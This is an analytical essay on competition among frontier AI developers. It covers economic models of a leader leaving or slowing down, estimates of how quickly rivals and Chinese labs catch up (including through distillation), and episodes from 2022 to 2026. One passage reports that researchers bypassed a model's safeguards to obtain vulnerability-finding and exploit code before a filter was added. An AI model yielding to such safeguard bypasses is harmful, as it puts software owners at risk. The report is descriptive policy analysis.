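### Leaving, being replaced and holding back

In Gan's model, if Alder leaves and nobody replaces it, the number of companies falls from three to two, the takeoff lasts nearly ten months longer, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53%. If a new company of the same size enters, the results are the same as if Alder had stayed. Gan treats the companies as identical, so he assumes that a replacement would behave as Alder did. His model shows what would follow from that assumption but can't test whether it is true.

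If Alder stays but cuts its research to 0.06%, the share a common rule would set, its two rivals also slow down, but only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. A milder cut by Alder alone achieves about the same fraction of the reduction from an equally mild common limit. The probability is 68% if only Alder cuts to 10%, and 52% if all three developers do.

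Most of that improvement comes from Alder itself. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%, because one of the three systems would have become much safer. The rivals' response lowers it by only about four more percentage points. Under Gan's formulas, Alder would finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize, so it would be almost completely replaced in the market.

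Leaving reduces the danger more than staying and doing almost nothing because of how Gan divides up the hazard. When three companies become two, he makes each remaining system carry half the industry's hazard instead of a third, which gives each company more reason to be careful. He also tries assuming that each system is as dangerous as before, however many there are. Alder's exit then lowers the hurdle only from 8.3% to 7.5%, which is almost the same hurdle the two rivals face when Alder stays and holds back. They would again put about 35% of their compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 56%, so leaving and holding back would have nearly the same effect. The second assumption seems to me a more natural description of separate systems that can each go wrong.

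### How much rests on assumed inputs

None of these percentages is an estimate of the real risk. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research, and sets κ so that three companies would choose that share. The model therefore predicts only changes from the three-company result, which is itself built in.

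Those changes are also sensitive to κ. Halving it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, slightly more than removing a company does. Nobody has measured κ, and if users treat models as interchangeable, as Arbel and Tokson argue, a head start may be worth less than Gan assumes.

If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so there is much less to gain. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three companies settle on 50% research, because impatience and the shared hazard are already enough to push them past it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. He reasonably argues that the probability should be higher in his model, which assumes a fast takeoff, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. The direction is more robust, since companies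 race faster than they would under a common rule in every case he reports.

### Safety audits without a speed limit

Gan also applies the model to the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which asks companies for safety controls and audits. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because every company can still choose its speed and so the hurdle does not change.

The Accord could still make the race safer. If audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, about as much as if one of the three companies had left. The companies would respond to the lower danger by raising research from 50% to 75% of compute, which would offset part of the safety gain. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the probability down to 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive,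 companies would again speed up, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

These assumptions are generous about what audits can do, since nothing in the Accord requires a company to spend five times as much on safety. The model also cannot represent an auditor who finds a dangerous fault and persuades a company to fix it.

### Would rivals follow a leader that slows down?

In Gan's model, Alder's rivals slow down if Alder slows down a lot, but they may not if it slows down only a little. A slight slowdown by Alder makes each rival more likely to win the prize. The rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution, but each further month of speed also improves its odds by more than before, which is a reason to hurry. For small slowdowns, the first effect is larger if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where Π is the prize and N is the number of companies.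 This is always true with two companies. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B, and Gan's main case is exactly at that threshold. With four, it must be worth more than eight times B. If there are many companies and the prize is small relative to B, a slight slowdown by the leader makes its rivals speed up.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more optimistic. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, they model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

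Armstrong's model gives a simple reason why this might work. Suppose again that Alder is at 1.5 and Birch at 1.4, but Alder now binds itself to full precautions, which lowers its score to 0.5. Birch can then win with precautions of just under 0.9 and has no reason to take fewer. The probability of disaster falls from 90% to about 10%, even though Alder loses. But if a third developer, Cedar, is close behind Birch at 1.3, Birch must stay ahead of Cedar too. That forces its precautions back down to 0.1 and returns the probability of disaster to 90%, so Alder's restraint no longer reduces the risk.

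In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms would practise pacing over time, deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of a firm's maximum development speed. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and the danger then grows or stays the same as the gap widens. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

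If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below that figure, racing is worth the danger even if both firms do it, and neither will pace permanently. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, racing is so dangerous that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. When the hazard is between the two figures, racing and pacing are both stable.

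In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.0, and the hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each and racing together is worth 0.34. If one firm has a small lead and the firms expect each other to pace, the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the follower races until it catches up, and then both pace. If the leader instead expects the follower to race whatever happens, the leader races too, because racing is worth 0.345 to it and slowing down is worth 0.340.

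Whether firms race or pace here depends only on what they expect each other to do, as in a stag hunt. This is a serious problem for the structural argument. A follower that catches up with a paused leader has replaced it in capability, but it may then pause too. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain, though even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because it would lose more than it gained by waiting for safety to catch up.

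### When rivals can't see each other's models

These results assume that each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose models stay secret for a period L before deployment. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret and have a lead of L(1 − g) by the time its rival finds out. The rival can start racing too, but it can't close the gap while both go at full speed. In the middle range of hazards, pacing survives only if L is short enough. In the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum L of about 0.6 units of time, which would give a cheating firm a lead of 0.3. When the hazard is high enough, pacing survives any delay, because even a secret lead isn't worth the danger.

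Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the company. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that openness may lead two rivals to cut corners if they learn they are close. The models differ because one describes a single race to a finish and the other describes a long relationship in which a firm can punish cheating. Frontier developers release models repeatedly, so the second is probably the better guide until a developer thinks the finish is near.

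### Withholding a release

A leader might also keep training new models but delay releasing them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model that decision with two firms and two periods. Each firm can deploy its system straight away, or test it privately and decide later. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The first to deploy gets a larger share of the market. Because developers build their systems in similar ways, one firm's experience also helps show whether the other's system is safe.

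Competition can make both firms deploy too early. If private testing were perfect, neither would learn anything extra from an early release, and together they would earn more by waiting. Each may still deploy immediately to avoid losing customers. In some cases, each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both may deploy early or both may wait. A leader that credibly announced a delay could then persuade the other firm to wait too.

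Competition can also make firms too slow. When private tests are unreliable, each firm would prefer that the other release first, discover any faults and bear the losses. Choi and colleagues find that as the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. At still higher probabilities, no firm would release early even if they coordinated. If a cautious leader delays, a rival might therefore delay too, particularly if the leader had been releasing first and exposing faults for everyone else.

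### Where the departing company's chips and staff go

When a company closes rather than just holding back, its chips and staff become available to its rivals. A model of an exit with no successor, as in Gan's two-company case, removes a competitor and also assumes that no remaining company gains from its resources.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises total speed and makes catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. The model therefore predicts that if Alder left and its two rivals divided its chips, the race would be slower and safer than it was with three firms.

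Whether it would be even better for the chips to disappear depends on how many firms remain. More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, more resources also let each spend more on safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, the effect on safety reverses. Firms then expect AGI to be bad for them on balance, but they race anyway because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances, and Dziuda, quoted by the University of Chicago, recommends fewer competitors with more support for each.

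In Gan's model, the two remaining companies would not move faster if they inherited the departing company's chips. They already choose to put only 11% of their compute into research. With 50% more chips, they could do the same research with about 7% and use the rest to serve customers. This is hard to believe of companies that are short of compute, and it happens because the model leaves customer revenue out of their objective. New companies matter much more in the model than extra chips do.

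| What happens to Alder | Catastrophe in Gan's model | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves; nobody uses its resources | 53% | Remaining firms put a smaller share into speed |
| Leaves; rivals divide its resources | 53% | Slower and safer than with three firms |
| Leaves; one equal company replaces it | 75%, as before | As before |
| Leaves; two companies replace it | 81% | Faster and more dangerous |
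| Stays but nearly stops research | 57% | Rivals slow down if the commitment is credible |

The 81% figure is based on the assumption that each of the two new companies has as much compute as Alder had. If they had to share Alder's chips, the figure would probably be lower.

When a developer leaves, its staff and know-how may go to one rival in particular, and in Armstrong's model the risk of disaster depends on which one. After Alder leaves, Birch's capability is 1.4 and Cedar's is 1.3, and the probability of disaster is 90%. If Alder's researchers join Birch and raise its capability by 0.3, its lead grows to 0.4 and the probability falls to 60%. If they join Cedar and raise its capability by 0.1, the two companies are level, neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. If they split up and help both companies equally, the probability stays at 90%.

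In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies don't learn from each other's capability research, so Alder's rivals lose nothing when it stops. The same is true in Gan's model, except in a special case where every company publishes its findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and the companies slow to the pace a common rule would set. In reality, copying is partial and takes time, so a follower can gain from the leader's work and still hope to overtake it. If Birch has been relying on Alder's work, Alder's exit would slow Birch more than these models predict, and Birch might take much longer to reach the level Alder would have reached.

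## How soon would a rival reach the leader's level?

Most of the economic models assume that a rival can build what the leader would have built. How soon it could do so depends on how far behind it is and how much of its progress comes from following the leader. Test scores are a reasonable guide to the distance between companies, but a much weaker guide to how fast a rival would progress without the leader to follow.

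### How often the lead changes hands

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus up to June 2026. None of them led for as long as 100 days, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

That figure makes the leading company look easier to replace than it is, because a company's new model often takes the lead from its own earlier one. For example, o3-pro took the lead from o3 and then lost it to GPT-5, and all three are OpenAI models. Scores and release dates in a later table from Epoch AI show that the lead passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI led three times, for about six or seven months each. Anthropic's two completed periods in the lead lasted six and twelve weeks,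 and Google's two lasted two and three weeks. Globaia, a website that redraws Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies by the time the top score had reached 174.

The time a different company took to match each leading model's score is a more useful measure of how soon a rival could replace the leader in capability. Rivals took nearly a year to match GPT-4. For the 16 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median in the same table is about three months. OpenAI passed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after 16 days, but no other company matched OpenAI's o3 for seven months. xAI's Grok 4 came within a fraction of a point of o3 after twelve weeks.

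Some of these changes are too small to mean much, since Epoch treats any increase as a new leader. Refitting the index can also change the order. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in one edition and 0.8 points behind in a later one, so which model led in the summer of 2026 depends on the edition.

### What a two-point gap means

In September 2026 the index put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 and its nearest rival at 165. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so two points are worth

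2 ÷ 14 × 52 ≈ 7.4 weeks,

or 6.9 weeks at a rate of 15 points a year. Before April 2024, when Epoch AI found the index rising only about half as fast, the same gap would have been worth about three months.

A single model's score is much less certain than this calculation suggests. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from about 159 to 166, or roughly three points either way, and three points correspond to eleven weeks. A rival that looks seven weeks behind could be level with the leader or several months behind.

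By mid-November, OpenAI had closed the gap on the ECI, where its GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2, Zvi reported in *AI #195*. Astra was still three points behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Google was close too. According to PYMNTS, Fable 5.2 had only just taken first place on that index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

If only the leader dropped out, another American company would probably reach its level within a few months, and may already be there. If the top two both dropped out, the remaining companies would be further behind. In July 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 162 in Epoch's table and OpenAI's best scored at least 161. The next company was Moonshot, in Beijing, whose Kimi K3 scored 157. The best models from Google, Meta and xAI all scored about 154 or 155, a level the leader had passed in December 2025, so these very rich companies were some seven months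 behind. The order below the top also changes fast. Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### Chinese and open-weight models

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. For open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, it puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index. At a pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The lag in months is probably shorter because the leaders improved unusually fast that winter, from 150 in October 2025 to almost 159 in March.

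Other estimates are similar. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind. The real gap may be larger than these estimates if models were tuned to benchmarks.

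The Next Web (2026) reported a much-quoted Stanford finding that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. That percentage compares ratings on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two ratings matters, and a percentage means very little. The difference here was 39 points, which means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but many of the questions people ask chatbots are easy enough for both models to answer well.

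*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. All the lags measured in months are of the first kind. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got a score that OpenAI had passed in March, so Moonshot was about four months behind in that sense. The second kind of lag has to be forecast, but past cases give some idea of it. In Epoch's table, no Chinese model matched o1 for seven months, GPT-5 for eight months, or o3 for more than nine months. A follower that is four months behind today may therefore need considerably longer than four months to catch up.

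### How rivals copied reasoning models

Reasoning models are an example of how rivals catch up. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, and training rewards the working that leads to correct answers. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 in December. The table gives the dates and scores of some rivals' reasoning models, from Epoch AI's data.

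| Model | Developer | Release | Time after o1-preview | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | – | 136 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 3 months | 143 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4 months | 140 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 21 January 2025 | 4 months | 136 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5 months | 142 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 6½ months | 145 |
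| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 28 April 2025 | 7½ months | 140 |

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so rivals could not train on it. They had to work out for themselves which problems to train on, how to reward good reasoning and how to keep it readable. DeepSeek started with its V3 model, which scored 133, and used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. An early version reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to follow, so DeepSeek trained V3 on a small set of readable examples before the reinforcement learning. The resulting model, R1, came out less than a month after V3 and scored almost 7 points higher. At the usual rate, the leaders would have needed about six months to gain that much.

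The release of DeepSeek's R1 wiped almost $600 billion off Nvidia's value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and many people concluded that China had caught up. By Epoch's scores, R1 had overtaken o1-preview but not o1. Google was the first to pass o1, after three and a half months. Google and Anthropic have published much less than DeepSeek about how they trained their models, so it is harder to tell what they had to discover.

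Researchers had long suspected that letting a model think for longer would make it more capable. The release of OpenAI's o1 may have spurred rivals by confirming this, as Arbel and Tokson argue. But DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model online by November 2024, only ten weeks after o1-preview, so it had probably begun work before o1-preview came out. Without o1, rivals would probably still have built reasoning models, but nobody knows how much later.

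### How a follower gains from the leader

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, uses the term "drafting" for the advantage a follower gets from trailing a leader. In cycling, a rider close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with much less effort.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is the best-documented form. It has many legitimate uses, such as making smaller versions of a developer's own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it, according to CNAS (2026). The dispute is over companies that do it to a competitor's model without permission. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a later report, Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, according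 to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic wants Congress to make such distillation illegal, so it has a reason to stress the scale, but the FBI and two other US agencies made a similar accusation in September. Many Chinese researchers see the matter differently. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

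Distillation saves effort because a follower can copy the successful answers that reinforcement learning produces and skip most of the failed attempts. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This experiment shows that distillation works, but not how many months it saves, because bringing a large model close to the frontier takes far more data.

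Followers can benefit from the leaders' work in other ways. The leaders pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments, which suppliers sell to everyone else for much less a few months later. Followers can also adopt compute-saving methods the leaders have already tested, read about promising techniques, hire people who know them, or steal secrets.

### Estimating what drafting is worth

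The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how much time distillation saves Chinese developers. In December 2026, ChinaTalk set out the estimate and extended it to other kinds of drafting.

The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has risen with compute, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated from limited evidence, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven that Epoch observed. ChinaTalk thinks drafting, which includes distillation and other ways of following the leader, helps China slightly more than distillation alone, and concludes that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without it.

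If this is right, the gap on the day a leader stops is a poor guide to how long a rival will take to reach the level the leader would have reached. Suppose Alder would have reached some level in January 2028 but stops work a year earlier, when Birch is seven months behind. Birch would reach that level in August 2028 if the gap stayed the same, but if it has been drafting as heavily as the Chinese developers, it may take until about February 2029. The extra delay would build up gradually, because Birch could keep learning for a while from what Alder had already released and published.

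The estimate depends heavily on how one counts compute. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, a 13-month lead works out to a little over three months per doubling. A Federal Reserve analysis, quoted by Just Security, put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five. At the same rate per doubling, that ratio would give a lead of about eight months, and distillation would explain only one month. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* uses a ratio of ten and treats a seven-month lead as the direct result, with no allowance for distillation.

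I think IFP's ratio is more relevant because it compares the companies that train the leading models, while much of a country's compute is used for other work. The gap between companies can be very large. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But the conversion from compute to months is rough, and IFP also campaigns for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which a high estimate would help justify.

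Another possibility is that Chinese companies get more out of each chip. If so, part of the 6.5 months is their own achievement and would remain if the leader left. ChinaTalk doubts this, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and should find more improvements. Still, Chinese developers have a strong reason to look for efficiency gains and have made important ones. American companies benefit from these advances too.

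### Hidden models and new defences

Epoch dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, whereas Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. What this longer lead implies depends on how one estimates the value of distillation. If distillation is worth 6.5 months, a true lead of nine months implies that China would be more than 15 months behind without it. If compute puts the Americans 13 months ahead and no more, distillation can account for only a four-month reduction in that lead. The evidence is too thin to choose between these two estimates.

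American companies have also begun to make distillation much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who are harvesting answers. Anthropic reports that its early evidence suggests a fall of 90% to 99% in the data distillers collect. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are judging their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through accounts in other countries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

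A leader's defences against copying are weakest in programming. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer can see what it did even if its reasoning is hidden. A follower can train on those actions, test whether the code works and then continue with its own reinforcement learning. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies seem to learn most heavily from leaders' models in programming, which is the skill a developer most needs to automate AI research.

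If the defences hold, the gap should widen even if no leader leaves. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports estimates that the gap, now three to six months, could grow to nine. That would support IFP's estimate only weakly, because a wider gap could come from either the defences or limited access to chips. The United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it cannot get enough chips.

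### What an American slowdown would do to China

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. This assumes that the Chinese developers would keep up their speed. If their progress depends on following the American companies, they would slow down too, and the Americans could slow down by more than their present lead.

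ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, American companies accept limits on compute or on the use of AI in AI research. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of compute delays a company less than one might expect. By the conversion above, halving the American companies' compute would shorten their lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

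In the second case, companies keep developing at full speed but wait longer to release each new model. Suppose drafting is worth six months to Chinese developers, and American companies hold their models for an extra six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change. China would seem to catch up at first on public rankings, because they would not include the newest American models. The example favors the Americans in one respect, because delaying release does not stop ideas from spreading through staff, suppliers and published research.

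Stopping distillation and slowing down are partly alternatives. If the new defences ended distillation, the American lead might grow to about 13 months, but Chinese developers would depend less on American models and so would slow down less if the Americans did. With distillation, the lead is about seven months, and an American slowdown would delay China by up to six more months. If the estimate is right, the total room for a slowdown is similar either way. It is also unclear how much room the Americans would want. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of the people asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead over China would be enough.

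China could still take the lead. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. This was reportedly partly for fear of the White House's reaction, and partly because copying Claude would help ByteDance close the gap but make it hard to get ahead. If other Chinese companies follow ByteDance, they may fall further behind at first but become better able to make progress without a leader to copy.

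### Would an American runner-up slow down too?

IFP's estimate applies to companies with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much closer to one another in compute. Under IFP's method, two companies with equal compute have no gap between them for distillation to close. The runner-up already does its own expensive reinforcement learning, and each of the three companies has held first place on the ECI at some point since 2024, which would have been very difficult for a company that could only copy.

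American companies still learn from one another. Researchers move between them, they buy data from the same suppliers, and each can see which of the others' ideas worked. After OpenAI showed that strong reasoning models were possible, Anthropic took about five months to produce one and Google about six. If OpenAI had closed in the summer of 2024, both would have had to bet on reasoning models without its example. So losing a leader might delay an American runner-up very little when improvement is steady, but a great deal when progress depends on a new idea.

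The leader's private models add to the doubt. Brinton roughly estimates Anthropic's internal lead at about five points, which is about four months of progress at the usual pace. A runner-up that matched the leader's public models might therefore still need months to match its private ones, and would get no help from models it had never seen.

If the leader closed, an American rival could take over much of its compute, while export controls would keep the best chips from Chinese companies. By IFP's conversion, a company that increased its compute by half would gain about two months once the chips were running. That could offset some or all of what the rival lost by having nobody to follow. Nobody has published an estimate of how much American developers gain from one another, so it is uncertain whether the rival would speed up or slow down overall. If the leader only slowed down, it would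 keep its chips, and the runner-up would lose an example to follow without gaining any compute.

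## What happened when a leading developer held back or was shut out?

No leading AI developer has closed permanently, so nobody has seen how its rivals would respond. But on five occasions between 2022 and 2026, a leading developer withheld a model, lost customers because of a government order or stopped part of its training. These episodes are fairly good evidence of how quickly customers can move to a rival, but much weaker evidence about the pace of research, partly because most of the pauses lasted only weeks.

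### 2022: Google and Anthropic wait while OpenAI releases ChatGPT

In 2022 Google was probably better placed than any other company to launch a chatbot. Its researchers had developed much of the underlying technology, which Siegler thinks should have given it a years-long head start. It had presented a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, but let the public try it only in a few narrow demonstrations. Anthropic, founded in 2021, trained its own chatbot, the first version of Claude, in the spring of 2022. It chose to use Claude for safety research rather than release it, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023.

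OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had roughly 100 million monthly users within about two months. In December The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, and opened it to the public in March. Anthropic released Claude the same month.

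A rival took a market that two more cautious companies had left open, and both then followed it. Of the five episodes, this one fits the structural argument best. But Google had commercial reasons for its caution. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google executives had told staff that wrong answers from a chatbot could damage a large company's reputation more than a start-up's. A chatbot that answers questions directly could also reduce clicks on search advertisements. A company that holds back to protect its revenue will stop once holding back threatens that revenue. Google's reversal is therefore weak evidence about how a company would act if it held back because it thought a model was dangerous.

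Anthropic is a better test, but its behaviour is ambiguous. It said it had begun to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company might well release its model at that point whether it wanted to avoid speeding up the race or was worried about falling behind.

OpenAI's decision also depended on what it expected others to do. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that some people at OpenAI feared rivals would release chatbots first, so the company hurried out an updated version of an older model while it prepared GPT-4. Google's and Anthropic's restraint could not reassure OpenAI because neither had promised to continue it, and in a stag hunt that kind of doubt is enough to make a company race.

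The rush to release chatbots did not speed up the training of GPT-4. OpenAI's system card for the model says training finished in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out. So OpenAI was also holding back its best model, which it did not release until March 2023. Google announced a competing product ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, but rivals needed almost a year after GPT-4's release to match it on the ECI.

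### Early 2026: the Pentagon drops Anthropic and signs with OpenAI

In February 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic had refused to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The label meant the department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products.

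Within hours, on the night of 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to run the company's models on the department's classified network. Judged by the contract alone, this was the quickest replacement of the five. The work itself could not move that fast, and the government gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude.

Whether OpenAI also matched Anthropic's conduct depends on what the new contract permits. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could use its models for all lawful purposes. It also said that the agreement ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Altman admitted within days that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance.

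If those limits work as OpenAI described, the department gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, and bad relations with Anthropic may explain the break better than the terms do. If the phrase "all lawful purposes" governs in practice, the department replaced Anthropic with a company that accepted terms Anthropic had refused. Outsiders have seen only extracts of the contract, so they cannot tell which is right. Either way, Anthropic lost the customer by refusing, and its refusal did not keep advanced AI off the department's classified network.

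The break did little lasting harm to Anthropic's wider business. That weekend, Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps. In May, investors valued the company at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Bove adds that Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts in July, so the exclusion was far from complete.

The episode can't show whether a rival would develop equally capable models in Anthropic's absence, because Anthropic lost a customer but kept its researchers and chips. In April it gave selected partners early access to Mythos, its most capable model. There is no sign that either company changed the pace of its research because of the contract.

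### June 2026: the government suspends Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

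The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if it was right, customers who switched to those models were using something no safer in this respect.

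The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

#### Where the customers went

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal blog, used OpenRouter's data to work out how much text customers sent to each company's models.

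| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
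| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The post's figures support a milder conclusion than its claim that Z.ai's GLM models took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost. Anthropic's traffic fell about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week Fable launched to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. That was two weeks into the suspension, and still over a fifth more than the roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before the launch. Most of Anthropic's customers on OpenRouter had apparently gone back to its older models, or never left them.

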